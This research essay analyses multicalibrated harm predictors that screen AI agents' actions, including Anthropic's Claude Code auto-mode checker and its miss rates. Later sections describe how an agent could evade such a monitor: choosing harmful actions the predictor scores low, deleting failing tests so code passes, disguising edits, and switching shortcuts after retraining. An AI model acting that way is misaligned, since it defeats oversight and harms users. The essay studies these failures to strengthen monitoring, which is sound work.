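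As in Christiano's example, the rule that gives every action a 1% chance of being objectionable beats this predictor by only 0.0001, so the guarantee rules the predictor out only if the slack is smaller than that. By the formula, making the slack a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels, or about 920 million in the smallest subclass.

Yet the fact that the predictor is missing is easy to discover. After about 300 labelled actions, there is a 95% chance that people have objected to at least one, which already refutes a score of zero. To estimate the rate to within 0.25 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

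1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0025² ≈ 6,100

labels, about two weeks' work for the ten checkers.

The general bound is so much worse because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible between actions. When people object to only 1% of actions, the losses of sensible predictors hardly vary. Tosh and Hsu also prove a bound that uses this low variation when estimating the losses of the listed heuristics. Its main term is about √(L log(number of pairs)/n_g), where L is the heuristic's observed loss. With L near 0.01, an accuracy of 0.0001 needs about 9 million labels in the subclass, a hundred times fewer than under the general bound.

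Nine million is still far more than 6,100, because this bound estimates each loss separately. The two losses mostly rise and fall together, since both are high on the same objectionable actions. On a single action, the difference between them is

(0.01 − y)² − (0 − y)² = 0.0001 − 0.02y

The difference between the two predictors' losses on each action has an average of −0.0001 and a standard deviation of only about 0.002. Comparing the predictors action by action therefore needs about 9.2 × 0.002²/0.0001², or roughly 3,700 labels, even with the allowance for 10,000 comparisons. When harm is rare, the bounds to look for are therefore those on the variance of the *difference* between two losses.

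A developer can also compare objection rates directly instead of using the loss. Suppose the predictor scores some listed sets of actions at zero when their true objection rate is 1% or more. With 1,200 labels in each of 10,000 listed sets, there is about a 95% chance that the labels for every such set include at least one objection. But small sets require a large random sample. If a subclass contains 1% of all actions and a tenth of those are big changes, the sample needs about 1.2 million actions to include 1,200 big changes from that subclass.

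The number of labels needed also grows in proportion to how rare harm is. For actions with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being objectionable, it takes 300,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one objection. No algorithm changes this unless the predictor can learn about these actions from similar ones.

When labels are scarce, it is better to use them to prevent the mistakes that matter most. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must recognise obstructions on the road. A classifier with a 1% error rate might make all its errors on parked vehicles and none on fallen leaves. If there isn't enough data to make the overall error tiny, the designers can choose tests that detect missed vehicles and accept more mistakes about leaves. For a harm predictor, this would mean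 using a short list of tests for the worst kinds of action and collecting most of the labels on those actions.

### Heuristics with adjustable cutoffs

So far the list has been finite, but many impact heuristics have a cutoff that could take any value, such as "deletes more than k files". This makes the list infinite, so we can't use the logarithm of its length. We instead count the different ways the heuristics can split the labelled actions into flagged and unflagged. A cutoff on one measure can split n actions in at most n + 1 ways, because it flags only the actions with the highest values, and there are n + 1 possibilities for how many it flags, from none to all n.

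Suppose we replace the 200 heuristics with every possible cutoff on ten measures of impact. These cutoffs can sort 10 million labelled actions in about 100 million different ways. Including the 50 subclasses brings the logarithm to about 22, compared with 9.2 for the original list. Allowing every cutoff therefore requires about two and a half times as many labels, a modest increase for a guarantee that no cutoff would have done much better.

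The general measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of actions that a class of rules can sort into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. A cutoff on one measure has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff can flag an action that deletes 10 files without also flagging one that deletes 100. A weighted checklist of ten features with a cutoff on the total has VC dimension 11. For a class of VC dimension d, the logarithm in Tosh and Hsu's estimation bound becomes roughly d log n. The checklist would then need about 2 million labels in the smallest subclass for a slack of 0.01. *Panprediction* allows infinite classes of both heuristics and subclasses, and the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the sum of their dimensions.

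Noarov and Roth extend multicalibration to infinite classes by choosing a finite set of representatives such that every subclass nearly coincides with one of them. A class of dimension d requires about α^(−3) + d/α² labels. Finding the representatives takes additional actions, but these don't need labels, and an agent in use produces plenty of them.

For tests that use the action and its label but not the score, Hu and colleagues show that the number of labels needed is determined by a similar quantity, the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only sortings that the tests can make by a clear margin. They also point out that this number depends on which actions the tests cover. If developers already know that read-only commands are never objectionable, tests confined to those commands need no labels, no matter how many tests there are.

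### The cost of computing

The number of labels needed grows slowly with the length of the list, but the computation can grow much faster. Suppose each action has 1,000 yes-or-no features and the list contains every combination of four of them, which makes about 41 billion subclasses. Together with 200 heuristics, these raise the logarithm from 9.2 to about 30, so the number of labels roughly triples. But a patching algorithm that checks each subclass in turn has to check about 41 billion of them for every patch.

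Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that avoiding this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning (finding a rule somewhat better than guessing). If a predictor is miscalibrated on some subclass, membership in that subclass is correlated with the predictor's errors. A weak learner trained on those errors will then find a rule that is also correlated with them. Using this rule to correct the scores improves the predictor, even if the rule is not on the list.

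Conversely, any method for building a multicalibrated predictor also gives a weak learner, because if any listed subclass is correlated with the labels, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the list must be correlated with them too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the method's running time must therefore grow, for some lists, at least as fast as a fixed power of the list's length.

These are worst cases, and practical learning algorithms often find good rules quickly. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes that the learner can call such an algorithm, an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle, to find the subclass that best fits a set of weighted examples, but cannot list the subclasses. For a class of VC dimension d, about d/α³ labels are enough, whereas earlier methods using such an oracle needed at least 1/α⁷.

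A learner that can't list the subclasses needs more labels. With d = 100 and α = 0.01, the optimiser-based method needs about 100 million, compared with about 2 million for a learner that can go through a full set of representatives. Okoroafor proves that the extra labels are unavoidable when d is at least about 1/α and the learner makes a reasonable number of calls to the optimiser. In the hard examples, a few subclasses would immediately reveal the predictor's mistakes, but they are hidden among a vast number of random decoys. Whatever examples the learner submits, some decoy fits them at least as well as those subclasses do, so the optimiser can always return a decoy. The learner then has to find the mistakes from labels alone.

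The bound on the number of calls, about d/α⁶, is also "reasonable" only by the standards of theory, since it comes to 10¹⁴ in the same example.

Checking a predictor that somebody else built can be computationally harder than training one. A regulator would need fewer labels than the builder, since about (d + r)/α² are enough to estimate the multicalibration error of a predictor with r different scores. But to compute that estimate, the regulator has to choose a subclass jointly with a sign for each score, and there are 2^r combinations of signs. Okoroafor proves that for some classes, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even closely approximate the answer, although the optimiser itself is fast.

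The Brier guarantee avoids this difficulty when the heuristics are few enough to list, because its tests have no separate sign for each score. Each test gives every action a fixed weight, which is the predictor's error multiplied by either the predictor's score or a heuristic's score. For each test, the optimiser can find the subclass with the largest total weighted error in two calls, one for overestimates and one for underestimates. With 200 heuristics there are 201 tests, so 402 calls check every subclass in the class, even if there are 41 billion.

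## Do real harm predictors already have this property?

Nobody would need to patch predictors if ordinary training produced ones that pass the tests. In theory, a large enough model trained to the lowest possible loss nearly passes. Real predictors range from nearly passing to doing worse than a constant prediction. Some checkers now screen AI agents' actions, but their published figures are too coarse to tell where they fall in that range.

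### What minimising loss achieves

The learner in the database example went wrong because it could use only one question. A larger model could add the missing question and lower its loss.

In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that neural networks of most sizes have room for such corrections. Suppose a network with n nodes fails, with error γ, a test that a smaller network with k nodes can compute. Adding a suitable multiple of the test's output to the scores lowers the Brier loss by at least γ², much as a patch does. The corrected predictor is also a network, with about n + k nodes.

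The original network might still be the best of its size, because the correction needs extra nodes. But the lowest loss that networks of a given size can reach lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the size grows, so it can fall by more than α between n and n + k nodes for at most about k/α values of n. At any other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the best for that size has a test error of at most √(α + ε). This holds even if no network of that size closely approximates the true objection probabilities.

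The same argument works directly on heuristics. Suppose the predictor's loss on subclass g is higher than the heuristic's. A network with k more nodes could use the heuristic on g and the original predictor everywhere else, which would lower the overall loss by the excess times P(g). If the extra nodes lower the best possible loss by at most α, and training came within ε of the best for its size, then

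excess loss within g ≤ (α + ε)/P(g)

This is Christiano's argument with its missing conditions added, and those conditions are hard to meet. To keep the excess below 0.01 on a subclass with 1% of all actions, α + ε must be at most 0.0001. If we set each to 0.00005 and allow 100 nodes for the switch, the theorem permits up to 2 million unlucky network sizes. Training must also come within 0.00005 of the best possible loss, and a developer has no practical way to check this for a large network.

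The theorem by Błasiok and colleagues concerns what networks can represent, and it doesn't cover any particular training method or the number of examples. They warn against concluding that fairness is automatic. For logistic regression, a much simpler class of models, the predictor with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the unknown best loss with a quantity a developer can estimate. Jin, Ngo and colleagues fit a collection of small decision trees to correct a predictor's scores, using only the score and the list of subclasses as inputs, and then run the same procedure on the corrected predictor. If the best possible rerun would lower the squared error by no more than ε, the corrected predictor's multicalibration error is at most √ε, apart from rounding.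 On six tasks, the rerun lowered the squared error on new data by at most 0.0001, which suggests a multicalibration error of around 0.01.

The initial run made a much bigger difference. For a language model that predicts whether online comments are toxic, it lowered the squared error from 0.0589 to 0.0516. Ordinary training had therefore left errors that you could find by asking a few simple questions about the score and the subclass.

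### Evidence from trained models

The earliest broad survey had more encouraging results. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) trained more than a thousand models on five tables of records, such as mortgage applications and credit defaults, and applied multicalibration algorithms to the models over 40,000 times. They also tested image and text models. For each dataset, they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the calibration error (roughly the average gap between scores and observed rates) in the group where it was largest.

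On the tabular datasets, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were usually already about as good on the worst group as the algorithms could make them. The algorithms typically reduced that group's error by 0.01 or less, although the reduction was 0.03 to 0.05 on the mortgage data. Models with poor overall calibration gained more, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much. That method ignores groups and replaces each score with its value on the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

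The image and text models had more room for improvement. The patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

Jin and colleagues trained the same type of language model on the same collection of comments, but used their own list of groups, and found a worst-group error of 0.119, about twice as large. Their trees reduced it to 0.025. So even with the same model type and dataset, whether ordinary training is good enough depends on the training details and on which groups someone checks.

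These errors are also large for a harm predictor. Hansen and colleagues' neural network for a medical survey had a worst-group error of 0.086, and tuning did not improve it much. If people object to 1% of actions, a predictor that scores every action at zero has a calibration error of only 0.01, so a model that counts as nearly multicalibrated in this research could miss the risk entirely.

Meta has evidence from models in commercial use. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) feeds a predictor's score and its other inputs into gradient-boosted trees, small decision trees that each correct the errors left by the previous ones. It repeats this with the corrected score until the loss on separate data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, the method returns the predictor unchanged, so it can also be used to look for errors that training left behind.

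The search usually found some. It improved the logarithmic loss of 88.7% of 120 production models. The median improvement was only 1.4%, but a tenth of the models improved by at least 26.5%. Some of this improvement may come from better overall calibration. The company's live tests are more informative because they compared the method with Platt scaling, which corrects only overall calibration. The method did significantly better for 24 of 27 models.

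Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. But their experiments show that more rounds can hurt performance on new data, so a developer still needs to stop early.

### Language models as predictors

Developers now often build a harm predictor by asking a language model for a judgment. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested this kind of predictor in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks. In a separate call, they showed the model each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct. The raw score was the probability it gave to "True" relative to "False".

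They then patched the score on two kinds of subclass. The first kind was topics, found by automatically grouping each benchmark's questions into 27 to 42 topics. The second kind came from ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Gemma4-31B, a larger model from another developer, answered these ten questions.

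The table gives the Brier loss on questions not used in the patching. The top row shows, for comparison, a crude rule that assigns every answer the model's overall success rate on that benchmark. The rule's loss can be calculated from the published success rates.

| Predictor | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
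| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Score recalibrated overall | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Patched on topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Patched on topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The raw score does worse than the constant on all four benchmarks. Recalibrating the score overall makes it beat the constant on all four, but only barely on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

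Patching on topics lowers the loss by a further 7% to 23%. This is good evidence for Christiano's worry about his own argument, because the model's input included every question it scored, yet it did not fully use the topic information.

Adding the reasoning subclasses lowers the loss by another 4.5% to 15.0%. That gain is less relevant to the worry, because the call that produced the raw score did not include the reasoning. But it shows how much a list of subclasses can leave out. Among computer-security questions that the topic-patched predictor scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the model got 74.7% right, but these figures were close only because two larger errors nearly cancelled. When more than one answer was seriously considered in its reasoning, the model was right only 50.0% of the time, with an average score of 75.6%. On the other 53 questions, it was right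 90.6% of the time, with an average score of 76.4%.

Fedorova and colleagues also ran a test closer to harm prediction, using BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses in which people have labelled each response safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B judged the responses, and the researchers patched its scores as before, with five more questions about how the model had reasoned about safety. On 4,680 responses kept for evaluation, the raw score had a loss of 0.166. Patching on topics reduced the loss to 0.107, and adding all fifteen reasoning questions reduced it to 0.102.

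On its worst topic, the raw score from a language model judging safety had a squared calibration error of 0.552, so its probabilities were typically off by about 74 percentage points. Because the Brier loss is never smaller than the squared calibration error, the score's loss on that topic was more than twice the 0.25 loss of a rule that always predicts 50%.

Patching on topics cut the worst-topic error to 0.068. Adding the fifteen reasoning questions then raised it to 0.106, even though the overall loss fell. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so this rise could be due to chance.

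Some developers build a predictor that contains a simple rule and adds to it. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe, which detects harmful requests from a weighted sum of a language model's internal activity. They freeze the probe and train extra terms that capture how parts of that activity combine. With the extra terms switched off, the monitor is the same as the probe. The terms raised accuracy by up to 10% on some categories of harm. But they are trained to reduce the average loss over all requests, so they could still make the monitor worse than the probe on some category, as happened with the databases.

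### Checkers that screen agents' actions

The systems closest to the harm predictors in Christiano's argument are already in wide use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A language model checks the rest, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

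The check has two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, decides whether to flag each action. If it flags one, the model looks at the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Checker | Misses | False alarms |
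|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Full pipeline | 17% | 0.4% |

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples. If the pipeline missed 9 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 9% to 30%.

The filter alone is sometimes a better choice than the full pipeline. If an agent takes a million actions and 1 in 1,000 is objectionable, the full pipeline misses 170 objectionable actions and blocks about 4,000 harmless ones. The filter alone misses 66 and blocks about 85,000. It therefore catches 104 more objectionable actions but raises about 81,000 more false alarms, or roughly 780 per extra catch, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than 780 false alarms. If only 1 action in 10,000 is objectionable, the break-even point rises to about 7,800. These estimates are also uncertain because the gap between the two miss rates comes from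 five or six actions in the sample, so the 780 could easily be 400 or 1,700.

A false alarm usually does little harm here, because the agent receives the checker's reason for the block and tries another way. Losing a production database could well be worse than 780 retries. But after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user. False alarms would reach the twenty-block limit about every 235 actions with the filter alone, compared with every 5,000 with the full pipeline.

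With an omnipredictor, users wouldn't have to choose between two checkers, because each could set a blocking threshold on the same score. Anthropic doesn't claim that its checker is an omnipredictor or that it is multicalibrated. It also doesn't break the results down by kind of action, but its account of the misses suggests a subclass worth testing. In most of the misses it examined, the model correctly identified the danger, for example that a command would overwrite shared history, but mistook something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", for permission to run that command.

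Among irreversible actions that follow a loosely related request, the crude rule "block anything irreversible" would have caught these misses, but it would also have blocked actions that users had approved. The published figures don't show how common approved actions are in this group, so we can't tell whether the rule would beat the checker on it.

Anthropic writes some simple rules into the system rather than relying on the model to learn them all. Besides the fixed rules that allow safe actions, it later added a category of actions that the checker is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. The result resembles the lists that Tosh and Hsu's Prepend algorithm builds, which use simple rules for some subclasses and a learned predictor for the rest, although people chose Anthropic's rules by judgment.

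Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the checker with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the checker blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). In 800 cases the checker blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 it allowed a command that the tester refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

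This is strong evidence that the checker is better than a person clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence that it beats simple heuristics. The commands were clearly dangerous, so a short list of forbidden operations might also have caught most of them. Because the comparison counts only dangerous commands, a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, and among those with the checker, 2.4% did. Users chose the mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

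Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic informally patched the checker against the ones that got through. On new attacks Anthropic had not seen, the patched checker caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Some kinds of attack may therefore get through more easily than before, even though the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

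### Auditing a given predictor

Since neither training nor a good average settles the matter, someone has to look for a heuristic and a subclass on which the heuristic wins. A reasonable audit would go as follows:

1. Write down the subclasses, the heuristics and the costs of misses and false alarms before looking at any labels.
2. Collect labelled actions that played no part in training, with extra ones from rare subclasses, and split them into a search set and a confirmation set.
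3. On the search set, set each heuristic's probabilities and compare its loss with the predictor's, action by action, within each subclass.
4. Train a collection of decision trees on the search set to predict the label from the predictor's score, the heuristics' scores and the features of the action. If the trees do better than the predictor on data they haven't seen, their questions point to subclasses that nobody listed.
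5. Recompute the worst differences on the confirmation set.

Without the confirmation set, the auditor would be fooled by luck, because the largest of thousands of noisy differences nearly always looks bad.

In the computer-security example, the published percentages imply that the model considered several answers on 34 questions and got 17 right. The predictor's average score of 75.6% implies about 26 correct answers. The shortfall is about 3.5 standard deviations, which is good evidence of miscalibration, although the researchers picked the example as an illustration.

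Seventeen successes out of 34 is weaker evidence that a rule predicting 50% would win on such questions. That rule has the lower Brier loss only if the true success rate is below 62.8%, the midpoint between 50% and 75.6%, and 17 out of 34 is only 1.5 standard deviations below that. An auditor can therefore often show that a predictor is wrong on a subclass well before showing that a particular heuristic beats it.

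Which predictor looks worse in an audit can depend on how the audit measures calibration error. Hansen and colleagues report the error in the worst group, however small the group is, so a tiny group can decide the result. Tax and colleagues divide the error in each subclass by the amount that chance alone would typically produce, then take the largest result. In their example, two predictors both have an error of 0.05, but this is 20 times the chance level for one and only twice the chance level for the other, which may be bad luck. In a very large subclass, though, even a trivial error can be many times the chance level, so an auditor should report the size of the error as well as the strength of the evidence.

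Another natural measure is how far the predictor's scores are from those of the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor. Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that in general no finite number of labels is enough to estimate this distance. Suppose an agent uses commands A, B and C equally often, with objection rates of 20%, 80% and 20%, and the listed subclasses are "A or B" and "B or C". A constant score of 50% is perfectly multicalibrated. But if the rate for C is really 20.0001%, the only perfectly multicalibrated predictor is the one that gives every true rate, and the constant is 30 percentage points away from it on average. The difference in C's rate could be arbitrarily small, so no finite number of labels is guaranteed to distinguish a distance of zero from one of 30 points.

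Derhake and colleagues propose a smoothed version of the distance that avoids this jump. An auditor who only wants to compare losses doesn't need it, because a tiny change in the objection rates changes the losses only slightly.

A failed search gives an upper limit on the predictor's disadvantage for the listed pairs, if the new actions resemble the audited ones. It gives much less assurance about everything else. Trees usually choose questions one at a time, by how much each reduces the loss. In the earlier example, people object to an action that changes the database or the code but not both. Asking about only one of the two doesn't reduce the loss, so the trees may never find the rule.

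The limit is also loose when there are few objectionable actions. If a subclass contains five and the checker catches them all, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 45%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 objectionable actions, all of them caught. Claude Code's default policy has more than twenty rules about what to block. Treating each rule as a subclass would require about 1,200 real objectionable actions, and Anthropic's test set had 52.

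## What happens when the agent's actions change after training?

The theorem compares averages over the distribution that the labelled actions came from, but the agent's later actions may come from a different distribution. Christiano worried about a weak agent with simple plans being replaced by a stronger one with cleverer plans. If the stronger agent takes the same kinds of action in different proportions, the guarantee can still hold in a weaker form, and a developer can calculate how much weaker. If it takes new kinds of action, or picks out the actions on which the predictor is wrong, the guarantee can fail completely.

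### A different mix of the same actions

Suppose a weak agent makes 1,000 payments. People object to 1% of the 900 that go to known suppliers and 11% of the 100 that go to new accounts. If the list contains only "payments", a predictor that scores every payment at 2% is perfectly multicalibrated. A stronger agent then finds better suppliers and sends half its payments to new accounts. People object to each kind of payment at the same rate as before, but the overall objection rate is now 6%, three times the score.

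Statisticians call this covariate shift. The frequencies of actions change, but the chance of an objection to any given action stays the same. Let w(x) be the ratio of an action's new frequency to its old one, which here is 5 for payments to new accounts and about 0.56 for the rest. An average over the new actions is then a weighted average over the old ones:

E_new[g(x)(y − f(x))] = E_old[w(x)g(x)(y − f(x))]

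If w is never more than B, then w/B lies between 0 and 1, and a test can use it as a weight. A predictor with a test error of at most α under the weight wg/B on the old actions has an error of at most Bα on the new ones. If it also passes the reweighted versions of the two tests in the Brier proof, then

excess loss within g ≤ 4Bα / P_new(g)

where P_new(g) is the subclass's share of the new actions.

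The payments predictor passes the original test perfectly but fails the reweighted one. If "payments to new accounts" had also been on the list, the predictor would have scored those payments at 11% and the others at 1%, and its average score would have risen to 6% along with the objection rate.

Developers rarely know w in advance. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to estimate an average outcome in a new population when w is unknown. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates w from unlabelled samples of both populations and uses it to reweight the old labels. This must be repeated for each new population. They prove that a single predictor can do nearly as well on every new population if it is multiaccurate under every w in a chosen class. The extra error is at most α, plus a penalty if the true w is not in the class.

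A test of this used two American health surveys. In the first, 27.67% of adults died within 15 years, compared with 17.57% in the second, so using the first rate to predict the second gives an error of 10.10 percentage points. Propensity scoring gave an error of 2.37 points, an ordinary machine-learning model 1.11, and the same model corrected for multiaccuracy 0.52.

The results were worse where deaths were rare. Among people aged 18 to 24 in the second survey, the true death rate was 2.23%, and the corrected model was still wrong by 1.76 percentage points. Objections to an agent's actions may be even rarer than these deaths. The choice of tests also mattered. In a second experiment, which was about voting, a predictor corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift but badly when a logistic formula had.

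A developer doesn't need to list the exact shift. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove a bound whose penalty grows with the distance between the true w and the nearest one the list can represent. In practice, people use simple approximations. For example, *CORA* (2026) describes a guard for phone-operating agents that weights its calibration data by how much more or less often each app now appears. The paper does not claim that this restores the exact guarantee. The weighting would miss the change if a stronger agent used the same apps in the same proportions but did different things in them.

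Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove that a predictor multicalibrated on a rich enough list has close to the lowest possible squared error under every covariate shift in a given set. This is a much stronger guarantee than matching a heuristic. But to guarantee an error within 0.03 of the lowest for a predictor with 100 different scores, the theorem requires a squared calibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small to confirm with any realistic number of labels.

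### New judgments and new actions

Reweighting cannot help if people start to object to actions they used to accept. For example, they may accept a command on a test project but object to it once the project has customers. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to such changes by letting the tests' weights depend on the label as well as the action. If the list of weights includes the ratio of new to old frequency for each action-label pair, no adjustment of the predictor's scores can lower its squared error in the new situation by much.

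This is weaker than it sounds, because an impact heuristic is not an adjustment of the predictor's scores. It uses other information about the action and could still win. There may also be no predictor that passes. If the label itself is one of the weights, then among actions with score v, a calibrated predictor must satisfy

E[y(y − v)] = v − v² = 0

so every score must be 0 or 1. The predictor would have to know every verdict in advance.

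The problem is worse for actions that never occurred in training, because their old frequency is zero and so no finite B exists. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) proves that one predictor can serve many reweighted populations, but it excludes this case by assuming that everything in the new population could have appeared in the old one. A predictor can pass every test and still give a score of zero to a new kind of action that people always object to. If such actions make up 2% of all actions, they can add 0.02 to the average loss.

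A screen could send unfamiliar actions to a person, but it needs a workable definition of "unfamiliar". Almost every shell command is literally new, because it contains a file name or value that has not appeared before. A practical definition has to compare features, such as the type of command and the folder it affects. The bound then assumes that actions with the same features are as risky as they used to be. A cleverer agent can easily break this assumption. For example, it may turn off backups through a small edit to a settings file, and that edit may have the same recorded features as a thousand earlier edits that left backups on.

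### When the agent selects against the score

An agent can also defeat a predictor by taking only familiar actions. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the actions a predictor scores at 0.1% is certain to be harmful, and that people would object to it. The rest are safe. The score is calibrated, and a screen with a 1% threshold lets all of these actions through. An agent that chooses only the harmful ones then has a harm rate of 100%.

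An agent can cause harm without aiming to. Deleting a failing test is often the quickest way to make a program pass its tests, so an agent that looks for quick solutions will tend to find that one. Suppose the agent draws up k plans, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm according to the predictor, and carries out the one with the highest reward, its measure of success. If harmful plans always have a higher reward than safe ones, the chosen plan is harmful whenever any of the k plans is, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

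| Plans to choose from (k) | Harm rate of the chosen plan | k × 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |

The last column is an upper limit for any agent that keeps one action in k, however it chooses which to keep. Such an agent cannot make any action more than k times as common as before, so B is at most k. Ye and Li's theorem gives a matching bound of kα on the predictor's average error over the kept actions, if the set of those actions is on the list.

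This bound is nearly useless when selection is strong. In the example, the harmful actions contribute an error of about 0.001 when averaged over all the actions with that score. An auditor who allows a test error of 0.001 would pass the predictor even if the harmful actions were listed as a subclass. To keep the error on the chosen actions below one percentage point when k is 1,000, α must be below 0.00001.

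### Adding the agent's reward to the tests

If the agent selects by reward, the obvious reply is to list "high reward, low score" as a subclass. For an agent that takes the best of k plans, this covers exactly the right shift. Let F(x) be the fraction of plans with a lower reward than x. A plan beats k − 1 random competitors with probability F(x)ᵏ⁻¹, so

w(x) = k · F(x)ᵏ⁻¹

This ratio depends only on the reward and rises from 0 to k, so it is a weighted sum of cutoffs of the form "reward above r", with weights that add up to k. If a predictor passes the test for every cutoff to within α, its error on the chosen plans is at most kα, for any k. Step calibration already combines cutoffs on the predictor's score with cutoffs on each heuristic, so a developer can get the required tests by treating the reward as one more heuristic.

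Suppose all the harmful actions in the 0.1% group are among the top 1% by reward. Patching would raise the score of those top actions to 10% and lower the rest to zero. The screen would then block all the top actions, including nine safe ones for every harmful one.

This reply works only if the predictor receives the reward as an input and people label enough high-reward actions, which are rare in a random sample. That reward must also match what the agent actually pursues, and for many agents built on language models, nobody has a formula for that. If the agent can tell which tenth of the top slice is harmful and the predictor can't, the agent can again choose only harmful actions whenever the predictor lets any from that slice through.

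### Retraining on the agent's new actions

Another reply is to label the actions the agent now chooses and train the predictor on them. But the agent may then change its behaviour again in response to the new predictor. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose use changes the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle of optimising a model and then deploying it, which shifts the distribution. Deploying a predictor f produces a distribution of actions and labels, D(f). The predictor is stable if it has the lowest loss on D(f) among the available predictors.

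Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the field's standard result on when retraining reaches a stable predictor. Each round multiplies the distance to it by at most

εβ/γ

where ε measures how far the data move when the predictor changes, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. (This ε is not the slack.) If the factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth. If it is 1 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

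An agent that picks the best available action can have a very large ε. For example, suppose an agent has two harmful shortcuts, A and B, and always uses the one with the lower harm score. It starts with A, people object, and the retrained predictor gives A a high score, so the agent switches to B. If the developer trains only on the latest actions, the next predictor has no examples of A and may give it a low score again, in which case the agent goes back to A. Keeping the old labels breaks this cycle, but people still have to object to each shortcut before the predictor learns that it is harmful.

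Labels may also be missing for actions that the screen blocks, for example if the labels come from complaints made after an action has run. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining only on accepted cases can be disastrous even when the population does not react. In their example, training on the full data would set a model's single parameter to one end of its range, while training on the accepted cases pushes it to the other. They assume that each unlabelled case's chance of a positive label lies within a known interval and train against the worst case, which keeps the result within a bounded distance of the stable predictor. A simpler solution is often to have a human judge label a random sample of blocked actions, since people can object to an action that hasn't run.

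How hard it is to disguise an action also matters. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that output a set of possible labels, such as "objectionable", "fine" or both, that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a given probability. L is the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. When L is below 1, the data needed grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the required accuracy and also guarantee that it will ever rule out a label.

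Suppose reviewers see the score and object slightly more often than it predicts, or slightly less. Retraining pushes the score towards 1 in the first case and towards 0 in the second, but a limited number of labels is not enough to tell the two cases apart reliably. In a model by Mahrous and Di Pietro of people who alter their features to get a better classification, L is inversely proportional to the effort of altering them. An AI agent can reword a command with almost no effort, so its L could be well above 1.

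Multicalibration avoids this impossibility result when the distribution of inputs stays fixed. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learner can then always find a multicalibrated predictor, however strongly the labels respond to the scores. The proof covers cases where the score influences reviewers, but not cases where the agent changes its actions.

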